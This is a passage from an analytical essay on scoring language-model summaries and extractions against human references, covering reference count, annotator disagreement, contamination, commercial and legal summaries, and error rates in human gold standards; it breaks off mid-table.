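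In the tax-court study, the formula gives 47 × 37 / 37 = 47, which is the number of issues that expert 1 found. Taken literally, this means that the experts missed nothing in the 20 shared judgments. This may be true, since the definition of an issue was narrow and both experts rejected the only two extra issues that the model proposed. However, the experts were far from independent, because they had spent 20 judgments learning to see issues in the same way, and the estimate would leave out anything that their guidelines led both of them to ignore.

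### How many references a ranking needs

An evaluator who only wants to find the best of several models needs to know whether another expert's list would rank them in the same order, but may not need the size of the pool.

Van Halteren and Teufel had no large set of machine summaries to rank, so they ranked their 50 human ones. They scored all 50 against one randomly chosen summary, then against another, and compared the two rankings. The correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.20 and ranged from −0.51 to 0.85 for individual pairs. In the pairs with negative correlations, summaries that ranked high against one reference tended to rank low against the other.

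They then built pairs of consensus summaries from random samples of the 50, drawn with replacement, and compared the rankings again. The average correlation was 0.40 with samples of five summaries, 0.53 with 10, 0.80 with 45 and 0.90 with 95. The correlation also depended on the quality of the references. Samples of 10 of the researchers' summaries, all by native or near-native speakers of English, reached 0.74, while samples of 10 of the students' summaries reached between 0.55 and 0.63. Van Halteren and Teufel estimate that 30 to 40 summaries as good as the researchers' would give a correlation of about 0.90.

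Commissioning 30 expert analyses of one inquiry report is impractical, but comparing models probably requires fewer. The 50 summaries were all written by people and were about the same length, so many of them must have been nearly equal in quality, and ranking near-equals requires a very stable score. A strong model and a weak one should be easier to tell apart.

The experiment also used a single document, and the quirks of individual references tend to cancel out over many documents. Van Halteren and Teufel cite a study of machine translation in which five translators, two of them human, kept the same ranking when each text had only one reference translation. The researchers concluded that one reference per text can be enough in a large collection, as long as the references don't all come from the same translator. Jha and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2004 for summaries, though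 using several references per document still gave better agreement with human judgements.

If a budget covers 60 expert readings and the aim is to choose between two models, 60 documents with one reading each will probably work better than 20 documents with three, provided that several experts share the work. But this plan can't measure how far the experts agree, because that requires at least some documents that two people have read. The tax-court researchers used a reasonable compromise, with 20 judgments read by both experts and 30 read by only one.

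### Questions with more than one right answer

Two references can also differ because the experts understood the task differently. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, using questions a doctor might ask about a patient being admitted to hospital. For example, a question about earlier kidney problems might cover the past year or the patient's whole life, and might or might not require the dates and doses of each treatment.

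They took 100 of the benchmark's questions and had a model write narrower versions of each, along with an answer to each version based on the patient's record. Four physicians then decided which of these answers would also correctly answer the original question. Of the 100 questions, 87 had at least one such answer, and those 87 had 3.2 on average.

Cahoon and colleagues then scored the answers of 38 systems (combinations of a model and a way of searching the record) against every valid reference and kept the best result. Average coverage rose by 12 percentage points, a relative increase of 31%, and average precision rose by 14 points, a relative increase of 45%. The best and worst systems kept their places, but one system rose from tenth to fourth on coverage.

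Keeping the best of several scores cannot lower a result, so some of this increase would have occurred even with poor alternative references. A short reference is easier to cover completely, while a long one contains more of what the system wrote. A system could benefit from both if the best coverage and the best precision can come from different references, as the method's description seems to allow. The rise is therefore an upper limit on how much the single reference had understated the systems' quality. A useful check would be to add answers to unrelated questions about the same patient as references and measure how much those alone raise the scores.

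Best-of scoring still makes more sense here than a union. A doctor who wants to know about the past year doesn't want the patient's whole history as well, and a union would lower the score of every system that answered only one version of the question. The derailment lists are different, because A and B were both trying to list the report's main findings, and each list is an incomplete answer to the same question. If A turned out to have listed causes and B recommendations, best-of scoring would be fairer, though rewriting the question would be better still.

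Higher scores are not necessarily more accurate. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra references improve an LLM judge's grading, using patients' questions about wounds and skin conditions. Each judge graded about 300 answers per subject and was given between zero and three reference answers written by experts. The table shows how well the judges' grades correlated with those of practising doctors.

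| References | Wounds, GPT-4o | Wounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Skin, GPT-4o | Skin, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Each extra reference helped for wounds, but for skin conditions the first reference more than doubled the correlation and the others added nothing reliable. Yim and colleagues suggest that the skin references varied too much. Some were replies from an online forum, and dermatologists had added two answers per question. With about 300 answers, differences of 0.03 or 0.04 could easily be chance. Still, the contrast between wounds and skin conditions is a reason to doubt that a second reference will help if it is worse than the first. Both judges are also old models, and a current model may depend less on references for medical questions.

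Yim and colleagues also held out one expert's answer to each wound question and scored it against the other two. GPT-4o gave these expert answers an average of 0.55 out of 1 and its own answers 0.61. In the human assessments, the experts scored higher, with 0.98 to GPT-4o's 0.86. GPT-4o's preference for its own writing may explain part of this reversal. Another likely reason is that its answers had three references they could match, while each expert's had only two.

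For the derailment lists, the model's precision against B is 53%, and A's is 50%. The model's precision rises to 67% against the union of A and B, but comparing that figure with A's 50% would be the same mistake, because A had only one list to match.

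## References written for another purpose

Experts A and B read the derailment report to list its main findings, which was also the model's task. Most published summaries have other aims. Suppose the evaluator saves the experts' fees by using a trade magazine's summary of the report as the reference. The magazine has space for five findings and its readers maintain track, so its editor leaves out the emergency radio and the late ambulances. With one-to-one matching, at most five of the model's 15 findings can match, so its precision can't exceed 33%. Every finding about the emergency response counts against the model even if the report supports it.

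Services that condense books have similar limits. A summary that takes 15 minutes to read has room for about 3,500 words, whether the book has 40,000 words or 400,000. Someone who pays for a summary of a management book probably wants advice to use at work more than the studies behind it, while a student with an exam on *Hamlet* wants the themes that teachers ask about. A model that lists the management book's evidence would score badly against a summary that focuses on advice, even if the list were accurate.

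The evaluator can remove some of the mismatch by giving the model the same brief the writer had, which in this case was five findings for people who maintain track, but this only works for choices that somebody has written down.

### Court summaries

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has written down more of its choices than most. According to *Multi-LexSum* (2022), the website posts its case material to inform the public about civil rights litigation. Legal experts write its summaries under strict rules on content and style, and each takes one to four hours. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) used these summaries as references for 12 models on 100 lawsuits. They scored most of the content with a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date and the remedies sought, and included the checklist's definitions in the prompt.

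Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the checklist, with an F1 of 59%. But 78% of the experts' summaries also contained facts outside the checklist, such as "The case is closed." On those facts, the highest F1 of any model was 17%. The models matched the experts far better on content the prompt specified than on content the experts added themselves. An evaluator who uses published summaries without knowing the writers' rules is mostly comparing content that the prompt didn't specify.

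Legal headnotes, which briefly state the points of law in a judgment, can be much more selective. *From Judgments to Issues* explains that Italian headnotes, called *massime*, favour issues that are new or that help courts interpret the law uniformly. A judge may spend most of a judgment applying a well-settled rule about deadlines, and the *massima* can omit it. If the tax-court researchers had used *massime* as references instead of paying for new annotations, their model would have lost precision whenever it correctly extracted a settled issue that the *massima* omitted.

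Ready-made legal summaries are still tempting because there are so many of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) describes one collection that pairs 7,130 Indian Supreme Court cases with their headnotes and another that pairs 793 UK Supreme Court judgments with their official press summaries.

The US Supreme Court publishes a fuller kind of summary, the *syllabus*. An attorney employed by the Court writes it and the Justices approve it. It has to include the facts, the case's path through the lower courts, the legal question and the answer. It covers only the majority opinion, so a model that read the whole decision and reported a dissent would lose precision. Some syllabuses also don't make clear to a newcomer what the case was about, so *Translating Legalese* (2023), which used GPT-4 to rewrite syllabuses for the public, had to add a request for a high-level summary.

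Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) tested in *CASESUMM* whether similarity to a syllabus is a sign of quality. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 5,455 opinions and their syllabuses, and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, which received only a prompt. They also included human-written summaries from Oyez, a free website, and Westlaw, a paid legal database. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which count the single words a summary shares with the syllabus.

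| Summary | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on syllabuses | 63.3% | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.2% | 37.1% | 45.1% |
| Oyez | 64.0% | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| Westlaw | 71.5% | 20.5% | 29.4% |

Second- and third-year law students then read 33 of the opinions and ranked five unlabelled summaries of each, including the official syllabus. They usually preferred GPT-4's summaries to Mistral's, and they found at least one false statement in about a fifth of Mistral's. They ranked the syllabuses above Mistral's summaries on accuracy and about level with GPT-4's. On every other measure, they ranked the syllabuses no higher than either model's summaries.

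The students made only 57 readings, so small differences in rank could be chance. But the reversal seems clearly due to training on syllabuses, which taught Mistral to write like the Court's attorneys and at closer to their usual length. Word overlap rewards both. It was a fair guide to whether a summary sounded like the work of a well-trained lawyer, which was one of the things the students ranked. Comparing items instead of words would remove most of the reward for style, but not the reward for length or for choosing what the attorney chose.

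### Abstracts and related-work sections

Authors write an abstract to persuade people to read their paper, usually within a word limit, so most of a study's limitations don't fit. Other researchers summarise the same paper for different reasons. In some review articles, the reference list has a sentence in bold under each of the most important papers, explaining why it matters. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 of these sentences, mostly from biology and medicine. One accompanies a study that traced a genetic influence on cows' milk production to a stretch of chromosome 14. The sentence is about applying the method to farm animals and doesn't mention milk or the chromosome.

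Lyu and Ke gave five open models the papers' abstracts and asked for summaries about as long as the researchers'. They scored these summaries twice, once against the researchers' sentences and once against the abstracts. The ROUGE-1 scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Average words | Against researchers' summaries | Against abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
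| Gemma 3 | 29 | 26.3 (1) | 19.3 (4) |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 24.6 (2) | 18.8 (5) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 23.8 (3) | 32.8 (2) |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 22.7 (4) | 25.0 (3) |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 22.3 (5) | 34.4 (1) |

The models rank in nearly the opposite order under the two references. The correlation between the rankings is −0.8, and the best model under one reference is the second worst under the other.

Length explains much of this reversal. The researchers' summaries averaged 25 words and the abstracts 192. Even if all its words appear in a 192-word abstract, a 29-word summary can score at most 26, while a 62-word summary can score up to 49. Against a 25-word reference, the longer summary has the lower maximum. A few very long outputs inflate the averages for Llama 4 and Qwen3, so their typical summaries were shorter than the table suggests. The reversal also depends on the scoring formula. On METEOR,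 a word-matching score that gives far more weight to coverage than to precision, DeepSeek-R1 came first and gpt-oss second against both references.

The models had also summarised these abstracts, so the last column mostly measures how closely each model followed its source. The researchers' summaries scored only 14.1 on it, below all five models. They scored 27.3, above all five, when compared with other researchers' summaries of the same paper. An evaluator who gives the model a full paper and uses the abstract as the reference should at least delete the abstract from the source first. Otherwise the model can get a perfect score by copying it.

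A related-work section serves its author's argument even more directly, because it is meant to show how the new paper differs from earlier ones. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used these sections from 63 computer science papers as references. Each system received a paper's abstract, searched for earlier research and wrote its own related-work section. A language model listed the essential facts, or *nuggets*, in the author's section, and the system's coverage was the share of these that its section contained.

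OpenAI's DeepResearch covered 39.2% of the nuggets, the most in the main comparison. Patel and colleagues' own system, running on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, covered 30.7%. When they skipped the search and gave it the important papers that the author had cited, its coverage rose to 52.8%. Finding the right papers was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but even with those papers the system missed nearly half of the nuggets.

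Some of those misses were presumably due to poor work. But a system can't tell from an abstract what its author wanted to say about each earlier paper, and a second expert given the same abstract and papers might miss many of the nuggets too. Patel and colleagues didn't test this. They list the human sections' coverage as 100%, but only because each section is its own reference, and they acknowledge that a different set of citations could be just as good. When a judge model directly compared how the sections were organised, DeepResearch had a win rate of 86% against the human sections.

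### When the model has already seen the reference

A model trained on a study guide to *Hamlet* can list the guide's themes without using the text of the play. Researchers call this *contamination*. The overlap then measures memory instead of extraction, and it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a document that nobody has summarised. Contamination may have raised the 73.8% overlap with SparkNotes that *Story Ribbons* reports, since all six works were well known.

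Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, tested how well models can summarise from memory. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 25 classics using two prompts. One contained only the title and author, and the other contained the full text and an instruction not to use prior knowledge of the book. Each model wrote five summaries of each kind per book. The two models then judged which summary was more complete in each of the 25 possible pairs of one from memory and one based on the text. A book's score could range from −25, if the summaries based on the text won every comparison, to 25, if those from memory did.

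The average was negative for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20, so having the text usually helped. The exceptions included *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, which scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini was the writer. *Ulysses* had positive scores in most combinations, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some. Fu and colleagues read samples for these four books and generally agreed with the judges. They also found that some of Gemini's summaries from the text of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, which partly explains why its summaries from memory did better.

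The paper's introduction describes a comparison with human summaries, but the experiment doesn't score any, so it can't show how much either kind of summary would overlap with a published guide. The judges chose which summary contained more without seeing the books, so a summary with invented episodes could have won. The results do show that a model can write a detailed account of a famous book without the text, and sometimes a fuller one than with it, so high overlap with a guide to a classic is weak evidence of extraction.

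Models' memory is less reliable for some books. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 50 books and includes a model's summary of Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* built around time travel, which isn't in the novel. Other summaries followed a film or television version. Models don't seem to recite the summaries they have seen. *Attention Flows* (2026) had nine models summarise 150 novels, from the text or from the title alone, and found only marginal overlap with Wikipedia's summaries. But it measured overlap with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, so the models could still have picked the same events as Wikipedia.

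The most direct test for contamination is to withhold the source. The evaluator asks for the list twice, once with the document and once with only its title, and compares both lists with the reference. If coverage is 60% with the document and 50% without it, the model could have produced most of the matches without extracting them. The 10-point difference measures extraction only roughly, because a model with the text might have found many of the remembered items even if it hadn't remembered them. The text could also prompt it to recall the guide.

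Evaluators can also alter the source. If the inquiry's report says the operator learned of the crack in March, they can change the month to May in the model's copy and see which month the model lists. A model that lists March can't have taken it from the altered copy. This can show whether a fact came from the source, but not whether the choice of findings did, since a model could copy the new date and still choose its findings from memory.

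A third option is to use documents that are newer than the model's training data. Of Dou and colleagues' 100 lawsuits, 83 began in 2025. Because the lawsuits were so recent, many were still open and only eight had settlement terms to report. The top models did very badly on settlements, but with so few examples it is hard to say how badly. Patel and colleagues used papers from April to June 2025 and planned to release a new set every month, since later models will probably train on the old ones. They also removed search results published after each paper, because a system could otherwise have found the paper and copied the section it was supposed to write.

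### Commercial products as references

*Story Ribbons* is one of the few public studies that measure a model's overlap with a commercial product. Heddaya and colleagues included Westlaw, but they compared it with the syllabuses, not with the models. There seem to be no published overlap tests for subscription services such as Blinkist, getAbstract and Shortform, or for the notes that financial analysts sell to clients.

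Licences are probably one reason. Heddaya and colleagues downloaded Westlaw's summaries by hand to avoid legal risks under their subscription, so they had only 156, compared with 622 from Oyez. Their results don't suggest that paying for a reference makes it better. The law students ranked Westlaw below average for completeness, clarity and style. Its summaries were about 150 words long regardless of the opinion's length, whereas the Court's syllabus grew by nearly two-thirds when the opinion's length doubled. With Westlaw as the reference, a model that wrote more about a complicated case would lose precision.

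Two summaries may also agree because one writer copied the other. Heddaya and colleagues had planned to include a third alternative, from the legal website Justia, but found that its summaries took much of their text from the syllabuses, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.97 between the two. Anyone who treated Justia and the syllabus as independent experts would conclude that legal experts agree almost perfectly.

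Some publishers may now draft their summaries with AI. If so, a model's overlap with them is partly agreement between two models, which tends to be higher than agreement between a model and a person. An evaluator can ask the publisher whether it used AI, or use an edition from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but a model is more likely to have trained on an older edition. A new summary that the publisher confirms a person wrote avoids both problems, but finding one may cost nearly as much as commissioning a new expert analysis.

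### The news references that failed

For years, researchers ranked news summarisers using two large collections of articles whose references were written for other purposes. In CNN/DailyMail, the reference is the set of bullet-point highlights that the websites put beside an article. In XSum, the reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article and the source is the rest of the article, so a name or number that appeared only in the opening sentence is in the reference but not in the source.

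These flaws mattered less while every summariser learned from the same references. They became obvious with GPT-3, which could summarise from an instruction alone. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) showed people summaries of 200 new articles, written by GPT-3 and by two models trained on the old collections. People liked GPT-3's summary best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, at least 20 points ahead of the next model. But GPT-3 scored lower than the trained models when summaries of the standard test articles were compared with the references. On XSum, its ROUGE-L was 21, while BRIO, one of the trained models, had 41.

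Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked people to rate the references themselves, which Goyal and colleagues didn't do. On average, raters judged 84% of the CNN/DailyMail references and 37% of the XSum references faithful to the article. For the best version of GPT-3, the figures were 99% and 97%. Across the systems tested on XSum, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27, so systems whose summaries overlapped more with the references tended to be slightly less faithful.

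Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. Raters liked these summaries about as much as GPT-3's. When the freelancers' summaries replaced the XSum references, ROUGE-L rose with faithfulness, which suggests that the references had caused much of the problem.

Researchers still use the old collections. In August 2026, *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) reported results on CNN/DailyMail alongside two newer tests that check summaries against the source. One of these, FaithBench, focuses on difficult summaries by recent models, where popular automatic hallucination detectors disagree. Other researchers use the articles but ignore the references. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a judge model reads each CNN/DailyMail article and scores a summary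 from 0 to 5 on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. *Thomson* (2026) tests judge models themselves, using 1,250 XSum summaries to see whether a model can tell a faithful summary from a hallucinated one.

Scoring against the source keeps the reference writer's aims from affecting the score, but it has failed before. Goyal and colleagues also tried seven automatic scores that needed no reference, and none consistently ranked the systems as people had. At least two had been trained using the same flawed references as examples of good summaries. Current judge models are much better, but they still make errors. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested judges on short descriptions of hotels, found that some marked too many errors and others too few.

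## Whether a single human reference can be ground truth

Evaluators of language models use the term *ground truth* for a standard that they treat as correct and complete, so they count every departure from it as an error. If expert A's list is the ground truth for the derailment report, the model made 13 errors. It left out four of A's items and added nine that A doesn't have, although it invented only one of those nine.

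For all 13 to be real errors, four things would have to be true:

1. The question has one correct set of items.
2. Every item on A's list is correct.
3. A's list is complete.
4. A read the report for the same purpose as the person who will use the model's list.

These premises are more plausible for some questions than for others. Suppose the report mentions 12 passengers who went to hospital and 31 others who needed treatment only at the trackside. The table compares a fixed field, the number of people injured, with the open-ended analysis that A and B wrote.

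| Premise | Number of people injured | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Yes, once the form defines "injured" (12 or 43) | No, several different lists could be equally good |
| The expert's answer is correct | Probably, and a checker can confirm it in a minute | Mostly, but every item is another chance to misread the report |
| The answer is complete | Yes, because one number is all the form asks for | No, B listed seven findings that A lacks |
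| The purposes are the same | Usually, though an insurer may count differently from a hospital | Only if A knew who would use the list |

The third premise depends on the first, because a list can only be complete relative to a rule about what belongs on it. No amount of checking could make A's list of "main findings" ground truth. If the evaluator asked for the inquiry's numbered recommendations instead, all four premises would hold about as well as they do for the number of injured people, and A's list could serve as ground truth once a second person had checked it.

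### How often human extractors are wrong

Fixed fields are the most favourable case for ground truth, but people still make many mistakes when extracting them. Most of the evidence comes from systematic reviews, where reviewers copy data from published studies into tables. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found only six studies of how often extraction errors occur and what affects them. In one of them, the median error rate was about 25%, and inaccurate data were more common than missing data. Experience made almost no difference to accuracy.

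That is somewhat reassuring for evaluations such as *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, whose "gold standard" came from two medical students and was checked by a surgical resident, but the rate was still about a quarter for everyone.

Other figures in this literature are easy to misread. The error rates of "up to 50%" in Mathes and colleagues' abstract refer to the share of reviews with at least one error, not the share of data that was wrong. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a study of 201 reviews, 85.1% of which had at least one extraction error. That figure is compatible with very careful work, because a review that copied 190 values with an error rate of 1% would contain at least one error about 85% of the time.

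Even the 50% is uncertain. Mathes and colleagues give the number of reviews in that study as 42 in their text but 34 in their table. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites what appears to be the same study and reports errors in 20 of 34 reviews, or 59%. Since 20 is roughly half of 42, the two papers may have divided the same count by different totals.

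The largest recent measurement comes from Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. In six ongoing systematic reviews, they compared ordinary human extraction with extraction in which a person checked the output of Claude, using versions from 2023 and 2024. Blinded adjudicators assessed 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. The human extraction was wrong on 11.0% of them and the AI-assisted extraction on 9.0%, with major errors on 2.7% and 2.5% respectively.

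The two extractions agreed on 77.2% of the elements. If Gartlehner and colleagues had treated the human extraction as ground truth, they would have put the AI-assisted error rate at 22.8%, about two and a half times what the adjudicators found. A perfect extraction could have scored no more than 89% against the human extraction. A reference with this many errors may be good enough for its original purpose, since most of the errors are too small to change a review's conclusions, but it is much less suitable for grading a system that is about as accurate as the people who made the reference.

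The same figures suggest that even fixed fields may not always have one correct answer. If every element had a single correct value, at least one extraction would be wrong wherever the two differed, so they could differ on at most 9.0% + 11.0% = 20.0% of elements, but they differed on 22.8%. If these percentages all have the same denominator, the adjudicators accepted two different answers for at least 2.8% of the elements, or about 260. Many of those were probably differences in wording or detail.

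### What adjudicators do not check

Adjudicators usually look only at disagreements, which saves a lot of time. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a planned study of 100 pediatric trials that will work this way. One team will extract the data by hand, and another will check what Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts. Where the teams differ, a senior researcher will read the paper without knowing which team gave which answer, and that researcher's answer will become the reference. Nobody will check the answers on which the teams agree, so if a badly labelled table misleads both teams in the same way, the error will go unnoticed.

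Double extraction doesn't remove all errors either. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues, 2026), three master's students worked independently and in duplicate to check 303 articles for practices such as data sharing, and an expert settled their disagreements. The expert later rechecked some of the cases in which this reference disagreed with one of three Llama models run on the same articles. The reference was wrong in 21 of 66 cases for data sharing, 10 of 60 for the use of reporting guidelines and 10 of 55 for registering the study in advance.

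These were the most suspicious cases, so the error rate across the whole reference was certainly below a third. But the 21 errors in 303 articles already amount to a 7% error rate for data sharing, even with two readers and an adjudicator. Rechecking only the disagreements also favours the model, because it can correct cases wrongly counted against the model but cannot find cases where the model and the reference are both wrong. Checking a random sample of the agreements would give an estimate of how many such cases there are.

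In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) also corrected their human reference whenever they noticed a mistake in it during the evaluation. Two reviewers marked whether each answer from three 2024 models contained an error. They agreed on 90% to 96% of the background information, such as who took part in a trial, but on only 76% to 87% of the outcomes, such as deaths. The lower agreement on outcomes is unexpected, since numbers should be easier to mark than descriptions. This may be partly because a description passed if about 80% of it was right, whereas a number had to be free of problems.

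### Why careful people disagree

In November 2025, three employees of Reliant AI, which makes software for literature reviews, presented a small test of how well people agree when they check a model's work. In Work, Bentley and Schlegel's *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction*, three reviewers with epidemiology abstracts in front of them judged whether 72 data points that a model had extracted from those abstracts were correct. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was only 0.204.

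Work and colleagues give no percentage of agreement, and this kappa is compatible with very different percentages. If the reviewers called half of the data points correct, two of them agreed about 60% of the time. If they called 90% correct, two of them agreed about 86% of the time. The exact value doesn't deserve much weight, because it comes from only 72 data points and a company that has an interest in showing that human labels are unreliable. The reviewers disagreed most about descriptions of the study population, probably because each had a different idea of how much detail was needed. But they also disagreed substantially about the type of measure, which had only two categories.

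Disagreements like these can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different response. If A writes that the operator's missed inspections began in February, but the report gives January, A has made a slip and will correct it once someone points to the page. If A counts 12 injured people and B counts 43, the form probably didn't define "injured", and the evaluator has to rewrite the instructions. A might also leave out the staff shortage because it played no part in this derailment, while B includes it because it could cause the next one. Here both have read the report correctly and understood the task, so rereading the report won't settle the disagreement, and a new rule would settle it only by adopting one of their views.

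Published error rates often mix these causes. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* compared three reviews of hip replacement that covered the same eight studies, using one of the reviews as the standard. Depending on the outcome, the other two selected different data in 8% to 42% of cases and copied data inaccurately in 8% to 17%. Mathes and colleagues combine both kinds of discrepancy into an error rate of 8% to 42%. But a reviewer may have had a good reason to select a different measurement from the same paper, and if another review had been the standard, the original standard would have been in error.

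Vinatier and colleagues likewise found that many of the labels they corrected came from different definitions of a practice rather than oversights. Experience seems to reduce disagreement but not eliminate it. In another study that Mathes and colleagues describe, experienced methodologists calculated nearly the same treatment effect for 61% of trials, compared with 46% for PhD students.

The simplest way to find out why reviewers disagreed is to ask them. Work and colleagues had their reviewers explain and discuss each disagreement after scoring. If a reviewer withdraws an answer, it was a slip. If the reviewers agree as soon as someone states the rule, the problem was in the instructions. Any remaining disagreement is probably a difference of judgement, unless the most senior person has simply persuaded the others.

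### One answer or several

When experts disagree, an evaluator can have an adjudicator choose one answer or can keep all of them. The case for choosing is strongest when somebody has to act on the result. A meta-analysis, for example, needs a single death count for each trial. If two reviewers read 14 and 41 from the same table, one of them swapped the digits, and keeping both answers would give a model credit for repeating the error. Adjudicators also have to explain their choices, and their explanations can become rules that prevent further disagreements. Accepting every answer, by contrast, makes the test easier where the experts were careless.

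In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued instead that disagreement between annotators is information about the material, and that forcing it into one label destroys that information. They had asked large groups of people to label how medical terms in a sentence were related, such as whether one treated or caused the other. People tended to disagree when the sentence was vague or the categories overlapped. The paper's list of seven "myths" includes the beliefs that one annotator is enough and that more detailed guidelines help. In 2022, Barbara Plank proposed calling such disagreement *human label variation*, because the word "disagreement" suggests that somebody must be wrong. She argued that this variation matters for evaluating models as well as for training them.

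Suppose 10 experts divide evenly on whether the inquiry blames the operator's senior managers, and the model answers yes. One adjudicator would mark that answer correct, and another would mark the same answer wrong. If the evaluator instead scores each answer by the share of experts who gave it, the model gets 0.5 regardless of who would have adjudicated. An answer that only one expert gave would get 0.1. Keeping the original answers also lets the evaluator adjudicate them later, whereas publishing only the adjudicated answers leaves everyone else to rely on the adjudicator's decisions.

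The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because each is right about a different kind of disagreement. Adjudicators should correct slips but not differences of judgement. A confident adjudicator may mistake one for the other. It would help to allow the verdict "both acceptable" and to report how often adjudicators used it.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Paul Röttger and colleagues make a related distinction between *prescriptive* annotation, where people apply one set of rules whatever they think of them, and *descriptive* annotation, where people give their own views. When they tried both on hateful posts, people with detailed rules agreed far more than people who gave their own opinions, and a short definition was not enough to produce that agreement. They recommend choosing one approach before starting, because data made for one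 purpose works poorly for the other.

For the inquiry report, a prescriptive instruction would be "List every failure that the inquiry says contributed to the derailment." If A and B then disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the instruction has a gap, and correcting these problems can produce a ground truth. "List the findings you consider most important" is a descriptive instruction. A and B can follow it and write different lists, each an accurate record of its author's view. Many evaluations of open-ended extraction give the expert a descriptive instruction, then score the model as if the instruction had been prescriptive.

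Rewriting every question as a prescriptive one is only a partial solution, because an answer can follow the rules perfectly and still be of little use. For example, the rule about contributing failures excludes the radio that didn't work after the derailment, which might matter more to someone planning for the next emergency than anything else on the list. The fourth premise, about the user's purpose, therefore needs its own check.

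### Whether a flawed reference still ranks models fairly

Evaluators often concede that their reference is imperfect but argue that its flaws affect every model alike. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) make this argument in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*. They tested five models on 52 papers from five fields, ranging from hotel energy use to eye disease. The models were asked for details such as sample sizes, variables and the strength of the relationships between them. Tan, a doctoral researcher in computer science, made all the reference annotations, with a written codebook and a second pass to check them. Tan, D'Souza and Auer warn that the absolute scores depend on one person's decisions but consider comparisons between models "less affected by any systematic annotator bias".

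There is good reason to think a single human reference can serve as ground truth. Suppose 20 findings belong on a list and the reference contains a random half of them. On average, a model that found 16 of the 20 will match eight of the reference's 10, and a model that found 12 will match six. Their coverage is 80% and 60%, the same as against the full list, though precision falls by half for both. Over enough documents, the better model will come out ahead even though the reference is incomplete.

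Tan and colleagues are also right to be cautious about absolute scores. The final questions for each field required exact answers, such as the number of different variables in all the papers. The models averaged 2.3% on the final questions about variables, methods and their relationships. The building papers alone had 126 different variables. If a second annotator had a 99% chance of agreeing with Tan on each variable, independently of the others, the two would produce identical lists only 28% of the time. Some differences might cancel out in the total, but even an expert could easily fail this test.

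The ranking argument holds only if the reference's peculiarities affect all models equally, and often they don't. Tan and colleagues scored answers under three rules. The strict rule accepts only exact matches, the medium rule also accepts answers with more detail than the reference, and the lenient rule accepts those with less detail too. For questions that combined a study's population with its size or location, the average F1 was 20.7% under the strict rule, 42.7% under the medium rule and 71.3% under the lenient rule. A large share of the score therefore depended on whether a model's answers matched the reference's level of detail.

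The effect on rankings could be large if models differ in how much detail they give. The table shows two hypothetical models answering the same 100 questions.

| Model | Exact | More detailed | Less detailed | Strict score | Medium score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 30 | 5 | 40% | 70% | 75% |
| Q | 45 | 5 | 40 | 45% | 50% | 90% |

Q scores higher than P under the strict and lenient rules, but P scores higher under the medium one. Changing the annotator could also change which system scores higher. If a more thorough annotator had written "children aged 5–18 years" where the reference has "children", some of P's over-detailed answers would become exact and some of Q's exact answers would become too vague.

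The real models' scores were sometimes very close. When each model received all of a field's papers at once, the top three on the population questions scored 46.9%, 46.0% and 45.7% under the medium rule. Another annotator could easily have reordered them. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the five models, came second on these questions but last on those that linked variables to units, methods and effects, where it was 30 points behind the best model. Another annotator would be much less likely to reverse a gap that large.

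### When the better model scores lower

The ranking argument fails more seriously when one model finds true items that the reference lacks. Suppose the evaluator compares the model from the derailment example with a weaker one that lists only eight items. Six match A's list and two are made up.

| | Items | Matches with A | Supported by the report | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
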